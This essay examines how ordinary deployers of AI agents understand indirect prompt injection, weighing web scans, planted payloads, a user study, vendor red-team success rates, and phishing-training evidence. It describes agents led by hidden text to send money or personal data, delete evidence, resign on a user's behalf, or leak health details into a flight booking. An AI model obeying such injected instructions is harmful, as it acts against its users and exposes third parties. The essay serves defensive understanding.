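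Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the count could have risen from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Each edition of the archive also covers a somewhat different set of pages, which could account for part of the change. The rise is a reason to keep counting, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, but the rise doesn't show that a typical user was in noticeably more danger in February than in November.

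In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, hand over a secret key, or run a command that deletes a folder. These would be serious if an agent obeyed. Others are harder to take seriously. One is an instruction to refuse questions about the page and write a poem about corn, another is to repeat the word "cows" throughout the summary, and a third is in a part of the page's code labelled "AI funnies".

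Sewani treats the request for exactly $5,000 as a sign that the author meant it to work, but a prankster could also have typed an exact sum. The post also claims that every case ends in a real-world action, but it shows only the planted text and identifies no agent that obeyed and no victim. Forcepoint sells a product that blocks such pages, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

As the news spread, some coverage blurred the distinction between planted text and successful attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the pages as "traps" waiting for agents to read them, which is accurate enough. But Freestone's *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (2026) reported that the technique "is now being executed against production AI systems in the wild", which neither Google nor Forcepoint had shown. A reader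 who believed Freestone and then saw nothing happen to their own agent for a year might reasonably conclude that the whole subject was exaggerated.

### What is on record as harm?

Few cases of harm have been publicly confirmed. The earliest were pranks, such as the hijacking of the recruitment startup's Twitter bot in 2022. Since then, most well-documented cases have been demonstrations in which security researchers attacked a real product and reported the weakness. Khodayari and colleagues cite one from 2025, EchoLeak, which could take data from a commercial assistant without the victim clicking on anything. A demonstration like this proves that the product was vulnerable, but not that a criminal ever used the method.

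In December 2025 Willison worried about the lack of headline-grabbing prompt injection attacks that had caused real economic harm, and asked whether anyone would care without them. Google noted in April that attackers did not yet seem to be using researchers' published methods at scale. The low count of incidents behind OWASP's 2026 list is consistent with both observations. Companies report attacks in surveys, but those counts may include failed attempts.

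Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, gives examples of everyday mistakes by agents, such as formatting hard drives and wiping a company's working database. People may learn from these mistakes to keep backups, but they don't learn that an agent can follow instructions in a stranger's email.

The record may also be thin because, as with OWASP's count, successful attacks go unnoticed or nobody traces them to a piece of text.

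### An experiment on noticing

*Are You Sure?* is the most direct test of whether people notice when an AI agent has gone wrong. Participants worked with such agents on a website built for the study, without knowing that anything was wrong. The researchers recruited 329 people through Prolific, which pays volunteers to take part in studies, and kept 303 after checking the quality of their answers. The participants were mostly young and well educated. About half used language models every day, and 39% worked in IT or another technical job.

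Each participant did three of nine tasks. Participants received a role, a goal such as choosing the best job candidate, and realistic files or an inbox.

| Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | A hidden instruction changed "University" to "Universität" |
| Choose a job candidate | Invisible text in one CV exaggerated that person's qualifications |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire raised the patient's score |
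| Assess a candidate's code | A comment in the code misled the agent about its quality |
| Answer a question with sources | A web page told the agent to stop searching and invent citations |
| Find out how to add a software package | A tampered guide led the agent to recommend a malicious package |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Health details from one booking appeared in the other |
| Review and answer emails | An email made the agent send out personal data and delete the evidence |
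| Compare ways to travel | A tool's description made the agent add $10 to a competitor's price |

The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When the researchers tested the nine attacks beforehand, 98.9% of attempts succeeded, so nearly every participant should have had a successful attack to notice.

The researchers also compared three kinds of warning. The mildest was a disclaimer shown once, at the start. The second was a persistent reminder, with an icon and a short warning beside every reply. The strongest was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious and stayed until the participant acknowledged it.

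*Are You Sure?* asked participants a neutral question about whether they had seen anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as sensing a problem. The rate was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Fewer people could describe what had happened, 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Beforehand, 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot problems in an AI's work.

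The abstract gives the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it must be a share of tasks. The results table lists 183 people in the disclaimer group, and no whole number of them rounds to 8.6%, whereas 47 of their 549 tasks does. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, sensed something wrong in at least one task. That is better than the abstract suggests, but most participants still went through three compromised tasks in a row without suspecting anything.

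### Heart surgery on a flight booking

The task with the two bookings, unlike the other eight, involves no attacker. The participant asks a secretary agent to arrange a health appointment and then to book a flight. The agent still has the first conversation in its context window. When it fills in the flight booking, it writes "recent heart surgery" under special requirements, although the participant never agreed to tell the airline.

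The same context mixing could put Marta's medical reason for postponing a meeting into an email to her client. It is also easy to miss, because the sentence makes sense on the airline's form. Some passengers do tell an airline about a recent operation, so a user who read the form might think the agent had been considerate. To notice the problem, the user has to remember that the information came from another task and ask whether the airline needed it.

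A participant in a study is also less likely to object than a real patient, because the surgery was a fictional person's and no employer or insurer would learn about it. If Marta looked at the form at all, she would probably recognise her own diagnosis faster than a volunteer would recognise an invented one.

### How much does the experiment prove?

The comparison between the warnings has a more basic problem. *Are You Sure?* reports randomly assigning 101 people to the disclaimer, 103 to the reminder and 99 to the alert, but its results table lists 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, so at least 82 people seem to have moved into the disclaimer group, and the paper doesn't explain why.

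This matters because random assignment would let the researchers credit the warnings with the difference. If, for example, they had counted people who never saw their alert as part of the disclaimer group, the alert group would contain mainly people who pay attention to alerts, and the alert would look more effective than it was. Something like this may not have happened, but the published numbers don't rule it out.

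Even taking the groups as they stand, the alert's advantage over the reminder is uncertain, because chance could easily produce a gap of 45 tasks out of 180 against 36. Both groups did clearly better than the disclaimer group, in which only 24% had noticed the disclaimer.

The researchers also knew what to look for because they had planted every attack themselves, an advantage that a real alert system might lack. A company selling an agent would need a program that recognises suspicious output by itself, and attackers would try to get past it.

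Some of the attacks were hard to notice. A participant comparing prices had no obvious reason to doubt that the competitor charged $10 more, and the email agent deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. Other attacks were easier to catch, since participants could have spotted "Universität" by reading the cover letter closely or checked whether the invented sources existed. The results roughly follow this pattern. With the alert, people sensed a problem in 40% of the cover-letter tasks and 50% of the search tasks, but in only 15% of the travel and email tasks. These figures are rough, because if the 60 people in that group split evenly across the three sets of tasks, 15% is three people out of 20 and 40% is eight.

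A low score on the hardest tasks shows that watching the agent's output was a poor way to detect the attack, not that participants were careless. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of people's vigilance, but it illustrates fairly well why using an agent teaches them so little about the risk, because a real attacker has every reason to choose an attack that leaves no visible sign.

The paper describes no comparison group whose agents worked properly, so part of the 8.6% may be people who would have answered "unsure" to a question about whether anything seemed odd even if nothing had gone wrong. The 2.7% who identified the attack are more reliable evidence.

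It is also unclear how much participants knew by their last task. The questionnaire for the cover-letter task ends by revealing that one letter contained manipulated content. The paper is inconsistent about when participants were asked about unusual output, describing the question in one place as part of the tasks and in another as part of a survey after all three. If participants filled in the questionnaire after each task, they had a strong hint before they started the next, and their failure to notice later attacks is more striking than the researchers claim.

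### Did experts do worse?

*Are You Sure?* claims to have found an "Expert's Paradox", in which technical professionals notice fewer attacks than other people. With the disclaimer, professionals sensed a problem in 6.8% of tasks and everyone else in 9.6%. The paper suggests that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and assume the agent is working for them.

The figures fit the professionals noticing in 14 of 207 tasks and the others in 33 of 342. If the two groups were equally good at noticing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The data are consistent with the professionals being anywhere from about 7.5 percentage points worse to nearly 2 points better. This range is too narrow, because each person's three answers are not independent.

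The two groups also did different work. One set of three tasks, covering medical reports, code assessment and software packages, went to people with relevant backgrounds. If those tasks were harder, professionals would score lower without being less alert. The most dramatic result comes from this set, where no professional sensed anything wrong with the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of the others. Those percentages would fit counts of zero out of 22 professionals and three out of 37 others.

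Some evidence still supports the claim. Professionals scored lower in all three warning groups, and people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed about half as often as those with less education (4.6% against 10.7%), a gap that chance would rarely produce. Unequal tasks might explain that too. But the experiment does cast doubt on the assumption that technical people will notice, because if expertise gave them a large advantage, the results should have shown some sign of it.

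This part of the experiment tested how well people notice prompt injection, not how much they know about it. A security engineer could explain how it works and still have no way to see the extra $10.

### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

Participants in *Are You Sure?* also rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet sensed it only 7.3% of the time. From this the researchers conclude that people know when a task is risky but don't behave more safely, which they call an "Awareness-Action Gap".

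The ratings don't show that participants knew of the risk during the task and failed to act on it. The sample questionnaire tells participants what the attack was before asking how severe it is. If the medical task followed the same format, participants gave their ratings after they had finished the work and learned of the manipulation. They may not have thought the task risky while they were doing it.

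Other results in the experiment are better evidence of a gap. About three quarters of participants said they often check an AI's output, but they noticed no more than the other participants did, about 8% in both groups. Confidence made no difference either. Some participants said they checked the first few results and trusted the rest. That saves time when an agent makes the same mistake throughout, but an injection in a single document can corrupt one result and leave the others unaffected.

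The developers who put off security work in Zhang and colleagues' interviews are a clearer example of people who knew about the risk and didn't act. One IT professional in *Are You Sure?* acknowledged the tradeoff, saying that agents were very effective at reducing manual work "despite security concerns".

That trade can be rational. *Are You Sure?* cites a 2009 paper by Cormac Herley, who argued that users often have good reason to reject security advice, because following it takes more effort than preventing the harm is worth. Marta could apply the same reasoning. Her assistant saves her half an hour every morning, she has never heard of anyone losing data this way, and the scans suggest that few web pages contain prompt injections. If she used it only to read public web pages, without access to private files, she might well be right.

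The reasoning is weaker for an assistant with access to her bank statements and mailbox. The web scans don't measure how often hostile email arrives, and one successful attack could do harm that far outweighs the time she has saved. The risk also rises if somebody targets her, because even a small failure rate adds up over repeated attempts. Someone can consider all this and decide to carry on, but carrying on only because nothing has happened so far means relying on evidence that may be very weak.

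### When nothing goes wrong

Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, describes how a clean record can mislead people. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" for a process in which an organisation breaks a safety rule, sees no harm result, and gradually comes to treat the breach as normal. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Data had shown that cold weather damaged seals on its rockets, but managers took the safe return of earlier flights as a reason to continue.

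Rehberger thinks companies are doing the same with AI agents. In his account, a team starts out knowing that a language model's output is unreliable and that something outside the model should check it. Under pressure to move fast, the team skips the check as a temporary shortcut. Nothing bad happens, and the team mistakes the absence of a successful attack for security, so it skips the check again. Eventually nobody remembers why the check existed.

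In the web scans, one page in 124,000 contained planted text. At that rate, if Marta's assistant opens 1,000 random web pages, the chance that it meets no planted text is about 99.2%. She would therefore see no harm at least 99.2% of the time even if her assistant obeyed every injection it read, compared with 100% of the time if it obeyed none. So a clean record is very weak evidence that the assistant is safe. It mainly shows that almost nobody has tried an attack, but she would naturally credit the assistant.

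Some responses in *Are You Sure?* look like this process on a small scale. Participants who missed the attacks often reported trusting AI more afterwards, even though their agents had almost certainly failed in front of them. The increase in trust tended to be greater among those who had seen the reminders or alerts. Some took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system. One teacher who used to think that an AI's work needed checking two or three times decided that "this was just fine".

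Still, the comparison with Challenger doesn't fit every deployer. The shuttle's engineers had a standard and could see damage that violated it. Many people who install an agent at home never had a rule about what it may read or do, so they have nothing to deviate from. They may also see no warning sign when their agent follows instructions in a hostile email. For them, the simpler explanation is that they never learned there was a danger. Rehberger's idea applies better to people, including vendors and security teams, who understand prompt injection and relax their precautions anyway.

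In his essay he argues from examples, but researchers could measure the drift he describes. They could follow the same deployers for a year, record every change to their agents' permissions, and regularly ask them how likely they think an attack is. If he is right, deployers should lower their estimates of the risk after each uneventful month and widen their agents' permissions, even though the agents are no safer. Seeing a blocked attack should slow or reverse these changes. To test that properly, researchers could run harmless attacks on a randomly chosen half of the agents and show their deployers the results.

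Several findings would count against him. People might set permissions on the first day and never change them, so there would be no drift to explain. They might give an agent more access because it has gained useful features, while their estimate of the risk stays the same. Or they might expand its access as quickly after seeing an attack as after a month without one, which would suggest that convenience matters more to them than the agent's track record.

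The limited evidence points both ways. Some OpenClaw users kept giving their agents more access, but their posts don't show whether they did so because nothing had gone wrong. In the World Economic Forum's survey, the share of organisations that assess AI tools before deploying them rose, when it should have fallen if precautions were slipping everywhere. Companies may be adding formal checks when they buy AI tools while the people who use the agents every day grow more relaxed, and a survey of organisations would not detect that change among users.

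## What do vendors tell the people who deploy their agents?

Deployers who learn little about the risk from months of uneventful use depend on the agent's vendor to explain it. Large vendors write openly about prompt injection, but mostly in research posts and in system cards, the long safety documents that accompany a new model. Someone connecting an agent to a mailbox has little reason to open either.

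### OpenAI's admission

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two months after the Atlas browser launched, states unusually plainly that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". News outlets soon repeated the line. The post also gives an example very close to Marta's case, in which a user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and one email contains instructions to forward tax documents to a stranger.

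OpenAI had found working attacks of this kind against its own product. It trained a language model to attack the browser agent, rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacking model could try a draft on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the draft. One of its attacks was an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to their CEO. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

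The post ends by advising users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account, read its confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

Most of this advice would not help Marta much. Her assistant has to be logged in to read her mail. Specific instructions make attacks harder, according to OpenAI, but in both of its examples the user had already asked for something specific. The remaining safeguard, confirmation requests, would protect her bank statements if the agent reliably asked for confirmation and she read the requests.

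An agent doesn't always ask for the user's approval before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a policy, included in the model's instructions, on when to pause for approval. In deliberately difficult office tasks, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, Astra sent unauthorised messages in 1.4% of cases and leaked data in 4.5% with the policy, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% without it. The policy made little difference to Astra, although it helped older models a good deal.

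OpenAI's warning against broad instructions is also in tension with how it describes its newer products. In September 2026 it updated the same card with an appendix about "dots", which it calls "always-on agents built to handle everything". Someone who remembers the warning might reasonably wonder which message to follow.

### What the deployer sees

Some protection is built into the product. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas launched with a logged-out mode and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users aware and in control when the agent works on sensitive sites. But a user who doesn't know about prompt injection may see logged-out mode only as a less useful version of the agent.

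Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always runs programs called probes, which check web pages and other tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds a program that blocks dangerous tool calls. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes auto mode as its strongest set of safeguards, but a cautious user could easily take the name to mean fewer checks.

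Programmers usually get the warning as a request for approval. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, compared seven programs that connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. An attacker who controls a tool can hide instructions in its description, which the model reads to decide how to use the tool. Cursor, a popular code editor, shows the command it is about to run and by default asks the user to click "Run". But the display may cut off the part that contains the hidden instruction, and someone faced with dozens of edits may approve them all at once. Huang and colleagues rated Cursor's risk as medium to high and Claude Desktop's as low to medium. These ratings are their judgement, based partly on published reports, and the products change quickly.

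OpenClaw explains its shared-session default in its documentation, which is useful to people who already suspect a problem. But the default affects everyone, including a family that never opens that page.

### Reading a success rate

Vendors also publish figures on how often attacks succeed, but these are harder to interpret than they look. Anthropic gives unusually detailed results for Claude Opus 5. The table shows its results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

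| Type of work | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Using a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

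A scenario is one test situation, such as a programming task that involves reading a tampered file. In the coding tests, only about 45 of the attacker's 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), but at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The share of scenarios matters more than the share of attempts to an attacker who needs only one success.

The averages also don't show how unevenly the successes were spread across scenarios. If all 40 coding scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts on each at a 0.56% success rate would have broken about 27 of them, rather than 13. In the computer-use tests, all the successes, about 15, came in a single scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. In the browser tests, no attempts worked in 118 scenarios, but more than 40% worked in the other 11. A deployer therefore can't take 3.70% as the risk to their own agent. The risk may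 be close to zero or far higher, depending on which scenarios their work resembles, and the table doesn't give them enough information to work that out.

The attacker in the coding tests was Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines automated search, training by reward and human insight. It had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. Anthropic argues that this favours the attacker, because a real one usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That seems right for a criminal sending the same email to thousands of strangers, but an attacker who had practised on Opus 5 itself might well have done better.

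Safeguards make the biggest difference in the browser. The result of 0 successful attacks in 129 scenarios applies only with auto mode on, and the 3.70% rate applies only with every added safeguard off, which never happens in Cowork. Anthropic published no figure for people who use Cowork with probes but without auto mode. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zero result, but 0 out of 129 is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2% of similar scenarios.

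The choice of model also matters. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 but 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. A deployer who assumed that a vendor's models were about equally resistant could greatly increase their exposure by switching from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5. With auto mode on, all attacks against both models failed.

Readers can't infer a trend from the results of different tests. Anthropic earlier reported that an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser, before safeguards. The later card gives 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Because the attackers and scenarios differed, the newer model may have been no weaker than the older one.

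### OpenAI, Google and the problem of comparison

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in its internal test, up from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to generate them. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and it trained Astra with an extended version of the same approach. A high score therefore partly shows that the model has learned to resist this particular attacker. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company, an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded against Astra at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases.

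The card also gives 99.99% for direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. A hurried reader could mistake this for the figure that matters to Marta, which is the one for indirect injection. The gap between the two was much wider for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against it, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones.

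Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, also within 15 attempts, but it used a different version of the benchmark from the one behind OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra. Anthropic's version had 1,130 attacks, and OpenAI's had 1,810 from a longer period. OpenAI's was probably harder, since the result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's. Some of the gap between Astra and Opus 5 may therefore come from the test.

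Anthropic's comparison also includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is not directly comparable. Gray Swan took the attacks from a competition in which Gemini was one of the targets, so the test includes attacks that participants developed against Gemini itself.

Vendors deserve credit for publishing these numbers, including the unflattering ones. VentureBeat praised Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 for separating results by type of work, and said that other vendors do not. For an earlier model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt, which rose to 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on. But using such a figure is a lot to expect of a sales manager who has just clicked "allow" on an agent. A deployer has to know how many attempts the figure covers, who made them and which safeguards were running, and then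 work out how closely the tests resemble their own agent.

### A hundred agents, scored from documents

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) is an attempt to assess agent security on buyers' behalf. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents from ten classes, including coding tools, browser agents and office assistants. They report that 98% had the lethal trifecta and that 83% of claimed defences had no public evidence behind them.

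The project calls itself independent and lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, the US standards agency NIST and other organisations. But Adversa AI, which runs it, sells AI security and so benefits if buyers are worried.

Adversa AI scored the agents from public documents. Its *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* states that the assessment is neither a penetration test nor a hands-on audit. According to its *AIRQ Introduction*, a series of AI programs collected the documents, built a profile of each agent, calculated the scores and checked them against the evidence. People reviewed the outputs that this process flagged and approved the final set. The scores reflect each agent's documented default settings, so a protection that the buyer has to switch on does not count. The AI programs also read pages written by the vendors they were scoring, so text planted in those pages could in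 principle have raised a score.

The 98% counts agents that have all three parts of the trifecta, however well their vendors have protected each one. To enter the sample, an agent had to show at least two of four abilities, among them using tools and acting on its own, so a figure near 100% is not very surprising. The figure shows that almost every agent on the list has the capabilities an injection would need to steal data, but not how many would follow the injected instructions. Adversa AI nevertheless announced that 98% of the agents ship "critically vulnerable", and Neelou and colleagues write that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production. Both claims go well beyond what a study of documents can support.

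The 83% is a share of the credits that AIRQ awarded for defences. The evidence for those credits was not public, but some of the defences may still work very well. Public evidence could be published research, code that anyone can inspect or, more doubtfully, a certificate of compliance. Neelou and colleagues found almost no relationship between a vendor's certificates and most of its agent's technical defences, so some of the remaining 17% may rest on weak evidence too.

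Neelou and colleagues report that no agent in their sample came with a prompt injection detector switched on. This conflicts with Anthropic's account, which says its probes run in every copy of Claude Cowork. AIRQ may have left Cowork out of the sample, the AI programs may have missed the probes, or Anthropic may have changed the default after the report came out on 3 June.

AIRQ's headline number could badly mislead a non-specialist. AIRQ rates each agent from 1 to 10 on attack surface (A) and blast radius (B, the damage it could do if hijacked), and from 0 to 15 on defence controls (D). The overall score is B × (A × D/7 + 5)/(A + 5). When D is 7, the fraction equals one and the score is simply B, so if two agents have the same exposure and that level of defence, the one that can do more harm scores higher. An agent with a blast radius of 8 would score 8, which is "minimal risk" on the recommended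 scale, and an agent with a blast radius of 2 would score 2, or "critical risk". The score makes some sense as a measure of how much capability a company can use, which is what Adversa AI says it wants to express. A small office that wants to know which agent could hurt it least would do better to look at the blast radius.

Neelou and colleagues found that protective settings are often off by default or cost extra, so buyers have to put together a safe configuration themselves. They judged only 11% of the agents they assessed to be both capable and well defended. They report that coding agents and agents that control a whole computer are the most exposed and have the weakest defences.

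These are also the agents that people most often adopt without asking anyone. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, Eugene Neelou, who leads AIRQ, describes them as self-serve products that spread from employees upwards and usually bypass procurement, where a company checks what it buys. A programmer can quickly install a coding agent without the security officer's approval that an expensive agent for a whole department would need. If Neelou is right, the agents that most need a reviewer to ask about hostile text are the least likely to get one. He doesn't say how many bypass review, but his point is consistent with office agents running on borrowed credentials.

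### How a flaw becomes public knowledge

Deployers of ordinary software can learn about flaws that other people find. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, sometimes for a payment known as a bug bounty. The vendor fixes it, and an organisation authorised by the CVE programme, often the vendor itself, gives the flaw a number in the programme's public catalogue. The entry names the product and usually the affected versions, and security teams then check whether they run any of them.

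Some prompt injections have been listed in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. One is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot listed as CVE-2025-32711. An attacker could send an employee an email that made Copilot leak company data when it later read the email while answering an unrelated question. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they could still learn from the entry that an email was enough to attack this kind of assistant.

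The catalogue works well when the software around the model has an identifiable fault. Huang and colleagues describe one in Cursor, known as MCPoison. Once a user had approved a tool's configuration, an attacker could use a poisoned version of it to run commands. The obvious fix is for Cursor to ask for approval again whenever the configuration changes.

Vendors disclose other injections without a CVE number. The resignation email exposed a serious flaw in a product on sale, and OpenAI responded by retraining the model. It told the public in a blog post that gives no CVE number, so a security team that watches only the CVE catalogue would have no reason to notice. Paying a bug bounty doesn't necessarily produce an entry either. Anthropic has run bounties in which outsiders attacked its latest model, and says it reported the results in its system cards. A success rate in a card shows how often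 attacks worked, but it doesn't give a deployer a particular flaw to look for.

Vendors have a reasonable case for handling injections this way. A catalogue entry is most useful when there is a faulty version to replace, and a model that follows injected instructions 0.2% of the time has no single fault to remove. Retraining may stop one attack but not a reworded version of it, so an entry marked "fixed" could falsely reassure people. Publishing an attack can also help criminals, including against other companies. Gray Swan chose the attacks for its benchmark because they tended to work on several models. OpenAI relies on secrecy for part of its advantage, since its attacking model can read the agent's private reasoning and outsiders can't.

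Critics answer that without notices, nobody learns about flaws, and a product with an empty record looks safe. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked, because the products that researchers examine most closely have the most reported flaws. AIRQ's own scoring can put vendors that disclose flaws at a disadvantage, because a published CVE raises an agent's attack-surface score and having none does not. Public tests of a defence can partly offset this, because they allow the vendor a higher score for that defence.

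The critics seem right that vendors should publish notices, but the vendors seem right to withhold the text of the attacks. A vendor can report what an agent did, which permissions made it possible and when it changed the model, without reprinting the injected text. OpenAI did roughly this when it described the resignation email, and readers learned that an assistant with access to their mailbox could send a damaging letter in their name. Very few of them could have used the description to carry out the attack.

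### When a warned user is harmed

A vendor that has published a warning can say that the user knew the risk. In his interview with Help Net Security, Neelou compares agents to cloud computing, where the provider secures its own systems and the customer is responsible for its own setup. The comparison works fairly well for a company with a security department, because it can refuse a connection, pay for extra protection or choose another product.

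It works much less well for Marta. She decides whether her assistant can send mail, and if she ignored a clear warning about that, she bears some of the responsibility. But the vendor decides how the model was trained, what the defaults are and when the agent asks for approval. She has no real choice if the warning was in a research post she never saw, or if the advice is to stay logged out of the mailbox she bought the assistant to read. Interviews with developers showed that they often assume the platform has taken care of security, so developers and vendors may each be relying on the other to handle it.

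Some of the people harmed will have received no warning. A client whose contract the assistant forwards, for example, never installed an agent or agreed to anything. That client will most likely turn to Marta first, whatever she accepted in the vendor's terms.

She may also find it hard to prove that she didn't act herself. Neelou and colleagues point out that current records can't show whether an employee took an action or an injection caused it in the employee's name. In OpenAI's example, the CEO would receive a resignation sent from the user's own account.

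## What should guidance say to deployers who lack this knowledge?

A warning can't protect Marta if she never reads it, or if she reads it and can't tell what to change. People who write guidance for deployers can try to teach them how prompt injection works, or they can press vendors to build agents that stay reasonably safe even if the deployer has never heard of it. Most published guidance does a little of both, but money and attention are limited, so it matters which works better.

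### The case for teaching the mechanism

Vendors have to leave some decisions to the deployer, because they can't know in advance which commitments a particular office wants its agent to make. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, so it might pay for a renewal. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

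People also remove default protections that annoy them if they don't know what the protections are for. One OpenClaw user took the repeated permission requests as a sign of a faulty set-up and wanted the computer to stop asking.

Knowledge also stays useful longer than any list of settings. Someone who understands that an agent may follow any text it reads can apply this to a calendar connection the vendor has just added, before anyone has written a guide to it. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI developers, similarly argues that the damage an agent can do grows with the permissions its user has granted, so users' knowledge of how to manage agents matters more as agents become more capable.

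### The case for secure defaults

Defaults reach people who never open a guide, and those people probably need the most help. Most of the independent developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed rarely looked at documentation. If David C is right about SQL injection, websites became safer when programmers' tools became safer, long after specialists had explained the problem.

Understanding the mechanism doesn't seem to do much to help people catch attacks either. Technical professionals in *Are You Sure?* noticed attacks no more often than anyone else.

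Today's defaults could also be much better. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* cites tests by Shan and colleagues (2026) of 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw, in which its built-in protection had an average success rate of just 17%.

The main objection to safe defaults is that they make an agent less useful for everyone, including people who would have used its full powers carefully. A mail assistant that can't send email looks worse than a competing one that can, so a vendor that adopts safe defaults alone may lose customers. Defaults also can't settle questions like the one about the subscription.

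### What phishing training achieved

Phishing training is the closest large-scale test of whether teaching people about hostile text protects them. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, sent its staff ten fake phishing emails. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, which covers more than 19,500 employees whom the organisation had randomly assigned to five groups. In four groups, people who clicked the link in a fake email saw a training page. The page was either fixed text or an interactive exercise, and was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, with a different combination for each group. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

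Training lowered the average failure rate by only 2%. The email's wording mattered far more, as some emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and others fooled more than 30%.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. Users who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email. But people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with, and Ho and colleagues leave that question open.

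All staff also had to take a yearly security course, with material from KnowBe4, whose African branch employs Collard. How recently they had taken it was unrelated to whether they clicked. That is a poor result for a mandatory course, but it compares recent training with older training, not with none, so the course may have taught something that lasted all year.

Earlier field studies of anti-phishing training had mixed results. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which trained employees did slightly worse than untrained ones. In a later, smaller study by the same team, training helped a little, but no more than an email that warned of consequences for failing again, so the reminder may matter more than the content of the training. *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work* (2025), a large assessment that graded its emails on a standard scale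 of difficulty, found training ineffective.

Mandatory training may work better. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) examines it as an answer to the failure of voluntary training, and Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) reports that employees were half as likely to fall for phishing emails after a year of simulations and mandatory lessons. But a drop over time is hard to interpret unless untrained people received the same emails, because the rate could also fall if later emails were easier to spot.

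### How far these results apply to agents

After a phishing course, people still have to spot each fake when it arrives. Advice about agents can be much easier to follow. If Marta turns off her assistant's ability to send mail, that one decision protects her even on days when she is tired or busy. The phishing trials are therefore strong evidence against teaching people to watch for hidden instructions, but only weak evidence against teaching them which permissions to refuse.

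The lack of interest in the lessons probably carries over to deployers. Somebody installing an assistant wants it to work, and has even less reason to read a training page than an employee who has just clicked on a fake email. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, people read 40 words in ten seconds, so writers of guidance should probably assume they have about that many.

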